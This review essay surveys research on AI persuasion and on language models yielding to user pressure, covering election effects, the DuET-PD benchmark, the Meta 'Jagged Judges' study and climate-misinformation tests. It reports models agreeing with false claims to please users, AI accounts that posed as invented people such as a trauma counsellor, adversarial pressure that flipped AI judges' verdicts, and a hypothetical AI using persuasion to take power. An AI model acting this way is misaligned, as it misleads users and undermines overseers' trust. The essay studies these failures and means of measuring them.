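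Stanford (2026) describes research in which chatbots tended to side with users who asked for advice about personal conflicts. The users became more convinced that they were right, and preferred the chatbots that agreed with them. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to reinforce their views. Velez and colleagues tested only arguments against what people already thought, so the small effect they found is not evidence that reinforcement is harmless.

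### The missing effects in the real world

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs that AI had influenced voters in the November midterms and found almost none, though some influence might be expected if models can outperform expert human persuaders. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that spending, but they lost heavily and did worse than the polls had predicted.

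This is weak evidence about conversations, because adverts are one-way. Polls in key races were also off by about four points, so a one-point shift caused by AI would be impossible to detect.

Tadepalli's figures from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters are more relevant. Only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, so even a very persuasive chatbot could have persuaded few of them. Between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations.

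Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also considers getting people's attention the harder part of persuasion. A model can produce arguments for almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to find people who will read them. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

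Attention alone may not be enough to change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI, with another person or with nobody. Participants found the AI more convincing and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. This shows that people can find an AI convincing without acting differently. It does not contradict the experiment in which Claude raised more than professional canvassers, because the advisers in Cheung's study were asked to give advice rather than to raise money.

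*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a real-world study in which researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. The AI accounts changed more minds than about 98 per cent of human users, partly by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor. But people go to that forum to have their opinions challenged, so the AI did not have to win their attention. Because the visible effects of AI persuasion have been so small, Linch still judges that AI is generally more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional.

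Linch expects this to change. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), he argues that models could soon become more persuasive than any human, and that this would help an AI trying to take power. Such an AI might need to persuade only a few people, and if they already worked with it every day, it would not have to compete for their attention as a campaign does.

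## Language models as the ones being persuaded

In a conversation with a chatbot, the user can also be the persuader. Suppose Marta tells a chatbot that the flu jab gives people flu. It correctly replies that the jab can't, because it contains no live virus. She calls this nonsense and repeats her claim, and at her fourth attempt the chatbot yields to the pressure, apologises and agrees with her. A nurse then tells the same chatbot that the clinic hours it gave her are out of date, and pastes in the new timetable. The chatbot also apologises to the nurse and changes its answer, but this time it is accepting a good correction.

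Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the apologies alone, so they test models on questions with known answers. Even then, a model can move to the right answer for a bad reason, because a model that agrees with anything a user repeats will also accept every good correction.

### Why a model that never moves is no better

Suppose a model and a user disagree, one of them is right, and the model either keeps its answer or adopts the user's. The share of disagreements that end with the model giving the right answer is:

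score = q × A + (1 − q) × (1 − Y)

Here q is the share of disagreements in which the user is right, A is the share of good corrections the model accepts, and Y is the share of false claims it yields to.

A model that never changes its answer has A and Y equal to 0 and scores 1 − q. A model that always gives way has A and Y equal to 1 and scores q. If the user is right half the time, both score 50 per cent. With a specialist who is right nine times in ten, the model that always gives way scores 90 per cent and the one that never changes its answer scores 10 per cent. With a user who is wrong nine times in ten, the scores swap. Neither model distinguishes good corrections from false claims, so its score depends entirely on how often the user is right. When the user is right half the time, a model can beat both only by accepting a larger share of the good corrections than of the false claims.

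### Measuring both kinds of movement

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) measured A and Y with a test called DuET-PD. The test has 1,300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and health, and 946 from SALAD-Bench, each with only one safe answer. The researchers used half the questions for testing and the rest for training.

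The model first answers a question. If its answer is right, the next three messages argue for a plausible wrong answer. If it is wrong, they argue for the right one. Each message states the supposedly correct answer and, in six of the seven versions, adds an appeal to evidence, logic, an expert, an official body, hope, or negative feelings such as fear and guilt. After every message, the researchers ask the original question again but leave this check out of the conversation so that it cannot affect later turns.

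The table shows results after three messages, averaged over the seven versions. The last column uses the formula above, assuming the user is right half the time.

| Model and questions | Right at first | Right after misleading persuasion | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 55.9% | 27.3% | 51.1% | 85.3% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini, knowledge | 43.1% | 12.4% | 71.3% | 96.4% | 63% |
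| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 37.4% | 1.3% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, safety | 85.2% | 74.6% | 12.5% | 26.3% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini, safety | 75.2% | 56.9% | 24.4% | 63.7% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 72.0% | 4.2% | 94.2% | 71.7% | 39% |

GPT-4o, now an old model, was the strongest of the nine tested. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell to 27.32 per cent, and it kept about half of its right answers. The paper's text wrongly describes the 27.32 per cent as the share of right answers that GPT-4o kept, but it is the share of all questions that GPT-4o answered correctly.

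Tan and colleagues see a trade-off in these results, in which more capable models become more stubborn. They point out that on knowledge questions Llama accepted nearly every correction, while GPT-4o accepted only 85 per cent. But Llama also accepted nearly every falsehood, so its openness to correction doesn't show good judgment. The safety questions are better evidence of stubbornness. On those, GPT-4o rejected almost three quarters of good corrections and scored lower than GPT-4o-mini, even though GPT-4o-mini gave up twice as large a share of its right answers.

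Even a large gap between the two rates doesn't prove that a model weighs arguments. The test corrects a model only on questions it got wrong, and it was probably less sure of those answers. A model that changed its answer whenever it was unsure would therefore accept corrections more often than falsehoods, whatever the arguments were. Researchers could check this by also arguing for a second wrong answer on those same questions. If the model accepted the second wrong answer as readily as the right one, uncertainty would explain the gap.

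The researchers also warn that newer small models yield more than their predecessors. On safety questions, Qwen2 gave up 44 per cent of its correct answers and Qwen2.5 gave up 75 per cent. But Qwen2.5 also accepted 66 per cent of corrections, compared with 33 per cent for Qwen2. The newer model changed both right and wrong answers more often, and its score by the formula hardly changed.

### Which tactics move a model

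Simply stating the wrong answer three times made the seven small open models give up 76 per cent of their right answers. Adding evidence lowered this to 74 per cent, and emotional appeals lowered it to 66 per cent. Similarly, in the experiment with simulated counterparts, repeating one sentence moved the ordinary counterparts more than GPT-5's arguments did.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini responded more to reasons. Repetition alone made them give up 32 per cent of right answers, and evidence raised this to 41 per cent. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models engage with the substance of an argument. If so, the models did not engage very critically, because the evidence supported a wrong answer. Evidence also raised the share of good corrections they accepted from 78 to 86 per cent, so it made them easier to persuade by about the same amount whether the user was right or wrong.

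In DuET-PD, the first message had the largest effect, and later ones added less. But GPT-4o-mini had written nearly all the messages before the conversations began, so the persuader could not respond to the model's replies. DuET-PD tests whether a model withstands a sequence of arguments, and a persuader that responded to those replies might be more effective.

### Training in both directions

Tan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist falsehoods and accept corrections. Their method extends persuasion-balanced training, which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues developed to teach a model both to resist persuasion and to accept it when appropriate.

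They used direct preference optimization, as in the counselling and debt experiments. GPT-4o-mini wrote an ideal reply to each message, refuting misleading messages and agreeing with corrective ones. Each turn produced two training pairs, one in which the ideal reply was preferred to Llama's original reply and one in which the right answer was preferred at the check that followed. Three turns gave six pairs for each question and tactic.

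One version of the model was trained only to resist persuasion, and another was trained both to resist and to accept it. Both also learned from pairs that rewarded a correct first answer. The baseline was a model without this training that was instructed to be cautious, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by incorrect information.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Right answers given up, knowledge | Wrong answers corrected, knowledge | Score, knowledge | Right answers given up, safety | Wrong answers corrected, safety | Score, safety |
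|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.7% | 98.7% | 51% | 94.2% | 71.7% | 39% |
| Untrained, with the cautious instruction | 94.8% | 98.6% | 52% | 81.1% | 87.3% | 53% |
| Trained to resist | 6.6% | 14.4% | 54% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 50% |
| Trained to resist and accept | 73.5% | 89.4% | 58% | 14.0% | 70.3% | 78% |

A model trained only to resist persuasion almost never changed its position on safety questions, and it scored 50 per cent on them, as the formula predicts. A test that measured only resistance to falsehoods would have ranked it first. Training counsellor models only against confrontation had a similar drawback.

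Two-sided training worked well on safety questions but much less well on knowledge questions, where the model still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers, possibly because the right answer to a safety question is always the safe one. The model could have learned to choose the safe option whoever proposed it, which would fit the improvement in its first answers from 72 to 89 per cent correct. That habit is useful, but it doesn't involve weighing arguments and wouldn't help with a question about contract law. The figure of 70 per cent for corrections also rests on only about 50 questions, because the trained model got so few wrong at first.

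### Repetition, mixed pressure and a persuader that adapts

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, used newer models and longer conversations. It tested nine models as judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to decide, for example, whether a chatbot's reply was safe, whether a comment was toxic, or whether a person or a program had written a text. The researchers then argued against each verdict, right or wrong, for ten turns.

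They first measured how often the models changed their verdicts without any pressure. When they asked the same question again, added a string of random characters or swapped the order of two arguments, the models' average rates of change were between 2 and 9 per cent. A rate well above this is probably an effect of the pressure.

The models gave either a yes/no verdict or a rating from 1 to 5. A rating counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points. The table shows the share of verdicts that had changed after one turn and after ten.

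| Kind of pressure | Yes/no, turn 1 | Yes/no, turn 10 | Rating, turn 1 | Rating, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| A counterargument from an invented expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Arguments from three invented reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| All four of these, in random order | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
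| A model that reads the conversation and adapts | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Repeating any of the first three tactics achieved little after the second turn, and models that changed their minds after a mild challenge usually did so almost at once. Crediting the argument to an expert with 15 years of experience added only two or three points by turn ten. Three agreeing reviewers had a much larger effect, but each also brought an argument, so the models may have been responding to the apparent consensus or to having three arguments to answer instead of one.

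Mixing the tactics worked better than any of the three milder ones but less well than repeating the reviewers' claims, which changed more verdicts in 13 of the 14 judging tasks. The researchers suggest that starting with a strong claim and repeating it works better than diluting it with weaker ones. Another possible explanation is inoculation. A model that has just defended its verdict against "Are you sure?" may hold it more firmly against the reviewers' claims, much as McGuire's students resisted attacks after reading refutations. The order of the tactics was random, so comparing conversations that opened with the reviewers' claims to those that opened with a milder tactic would help test this.

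The adaptive persuader was a language model instructed to find the weakest point in the judge's reasoning and not to repeat failed arguments. At first it did no better than the three reviewers, but it kept changing verdicts after the fixed tactics had stopped working. The paper's summary gives a higher figure, 62 to 91 per cent depending on the judge. That figure counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded, which gives the adaptive approach three attempts.

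These results don't show how much of the persuader's success came from adapting, because it also wrote a new argument every turn, whereas the fixed tactics reused old ones. A persuader with ten different arguments prepared in advance would make a fairer comparison. Success also depended on which model was persuading which. Claude 4.6 Opus changed 70 per cent of its own verdicts when it played both parts, compared with 47 per cent for judges from other companies. Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed 19 per cent of its own and 36 per cent of the others'. Results from models that practise persuasion on copies of themselves may therefore be a poor guide to how well they would persuade anyone else.

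### Whether the changes did harm

Arguing with these judges made them less accurate on average. On the five of six datasets that have correct labels, 56 to 63 per cent of the judges' changes moved away from the label with the fixed tactics, and 70 per cent did with the adaptive persuader.

The percentages are weaker evidence against the judges than they appear, because they depend on how often the first verdicts were right. On a yes/no question, a change of verdict does harm if the first verdict was right and helps otherwise. If 70 per cent of the first verdicts were right and a judge changed verdicts at random, 70 per cent of the changes would do harm. A lower share would mean that the judge was more likely to change a wrong verdict than a right one. The challenges also opposed every verdict, whereas a user who objected mainly to mistakes would help the judge more.

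Some of the questions had no clear answer, and judges changed their verdicts most on items where the nine models had disagreed before any pressure began. In one dataset, the three reviewers changed 37 per cent of yes/no verdicts when human labellers had been split, and 27 per cent when the humans had all agreed. The researchers had deliberately chosen borderline items. On an ordinary sample from the same dataset, the fixed tactics changed 12 to 20 per cent of verdicts instead of 18 to 29 per cent, but the adaptive persuaders did just as well as they had on the borderline items.

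### Reasoning as a source of resistance

The best evidence on reasoning comes from a comparison of two versions of Grok-4.1. Averaged over all the kinds of pressure, the version that reasoned before answering kept 81 per cent of its verdicts, while the version that did not kept 65 per cent. The reasoning version kept more of its verdicts in 12 of the 14 tasks. The two exceptions both involved recognising AI-written text, where a judge can rely only on style.

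The other two models with reasoning switched on, both from Google, kept about 80 per cent of their verdicts. The OpenAI and Anthropic models, which ran without reasoning, kept between 42 and 70 per cent. The ranking may reflect the reasoning setting as much as differences between the companies' models.

GPT-5 came last, at 42 per cent, but it never conceded when Jones and colleagues told it to defend an answer. A model's firmness seems to depend heavily on whether it is told to defend a view or to reach one.

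Reasoning did not always make verdicts steadier. Without any pressure, Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed its verdicts 9 per cent of the time, more often than any other judge. The comparison also cannot show that reasoning helps a model tell a good correction from a bad one, because a model that never changed a verdict would have scored 100 per cent. Running DuET-PD on one model with reasoning switched on and off would be a better test.

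The University of Arizona press release *Study* reports that, of seven older models, DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuadable when users became increasingly argumentative. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before answering, so this looks like a counterexample, but the model ranked first mostly because of its sarcastic answers, which the researchers could not reliably interpret.

### Changing back and forth

The Arizona researchers also found that some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement during a conversation, which they call "reverberation". Such a model could pass or fail a test that scores only the last answer, depending on when the conversation stops, so it makes sense to check after every turn, as DuET-PD does.

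Of the seven models, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation after users repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven yielded more on obscure topics. The researchers suggest that models resist better on subjects with more training data, which would also fit Llama's weakness on hard exam questions.

Four of the models, including GPT-4o, corrected every error when they had a second chance. However, GPT-4o also gave up about half its right answers under misleading persuasion in DuET-PD, so a user who asks it to think again cannot safely assume that the second answer is better.

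### Climate questions

University College London and UNESCO tested more recent systems on climate science, covering up to 33 models in 13 languages. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that they presented their findings at the COP31 climate conference in November.

InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that the best models answered 88 to 96 per cent of basic factual questions correctly. In a separate experiment, researchers repeatedly disputed right answers from 15 models, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points in all of them. When a model abandoned a right answer, it did so at the first objection about 80 per cent of the time. Every model abandoned a right answer after enough attempts.

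The concentration at the first objection agrees with DuET-PD and with the mild challenges in the Meta study. The narrow range is more surprising, because judges in the Meta study differed widely. For example, after one fixed challenge, GPT-5 changed 32 per cent of its verdicts and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7 per cent. The climate report doesn't allow a closer comparison because, according to *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026), it names only two of the 15 models and gives no separate results for any of them.

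Illingworth tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations about three false climate claims. Like the UCL and UNESCO researchers, he disagreed with the chatbots, posed as an expert and argued from invented evidence. Only ChatGPT gave way, after he said he was a scientist. The test was too small to contradict the larger study, but it suggests that a user's choice of chatbot matters.

The climate experiment also tested pushback only against correct answers, so a model that rejected every correction would have scored best.

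### Whether the user's manner matters

Marta, Owen and Jun would each talk to a chatbot differently, but neither DuET-PD nor the Meta study varied the user's attitude. DuET-PD's appeals to fear and guilt come closest to doing so, although trying to frighten a model is different from being angry with it. On the small models, these appeals worked less well than repetition alone.

The bargaining experiments showed that anger can win concessions from some models. But a negotiation has no correct price, so these experiments can't show whether anger would make a model abandon a correct factual claim.

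In an experiment described by the University of Oxford (2026), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Cherwell (2026), an Oxford student newspaper, reports that the gap in accuracy between the warm and original versions widened by 60 per cent when users expressed sadness. Warmth is therefore riskier with a sad user, but this result doesn't show how much sadness affects an ordinary model.

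Other research concerns users' apparent beliefs or phrasing. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) describes tests by the campaign group Global Witness, in which Grok gave climate conspiracy theories to a user who appeared to distrust science, though someone can distrust scientists and still be polite to a chatbot. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* mentions a study in which changing the tone, pronouns and other cues in accounts of personal conflicts could reverse a model's moral advice.

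The evidence on hostility is therefore thin, and these studies offer almost none on indifference or evasiveness. Counting how often a model changes its answer wouldn't reveal much about how it handles Owen or Jun, because neither would dispute the answer. Owen would shrug at it, and Jun would agree and ask about the canteen. With them, a model's likely failure is to drop an important point, such as a warning that Owen's elderly parent is at risk from flu.

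An experiment could give several simulated users the same false claim and argument for it, and change only their manner. One would be polite, one insulting, one bored, and one would keep changing the subject. The researchers would check the model's answer after every turn, and whether it returned to any point the user had ignored. They would repeat the conversations with a true claim. If the model accepted both claims more often when the user was insulting, it would be responding to the hostility and not to the argument.
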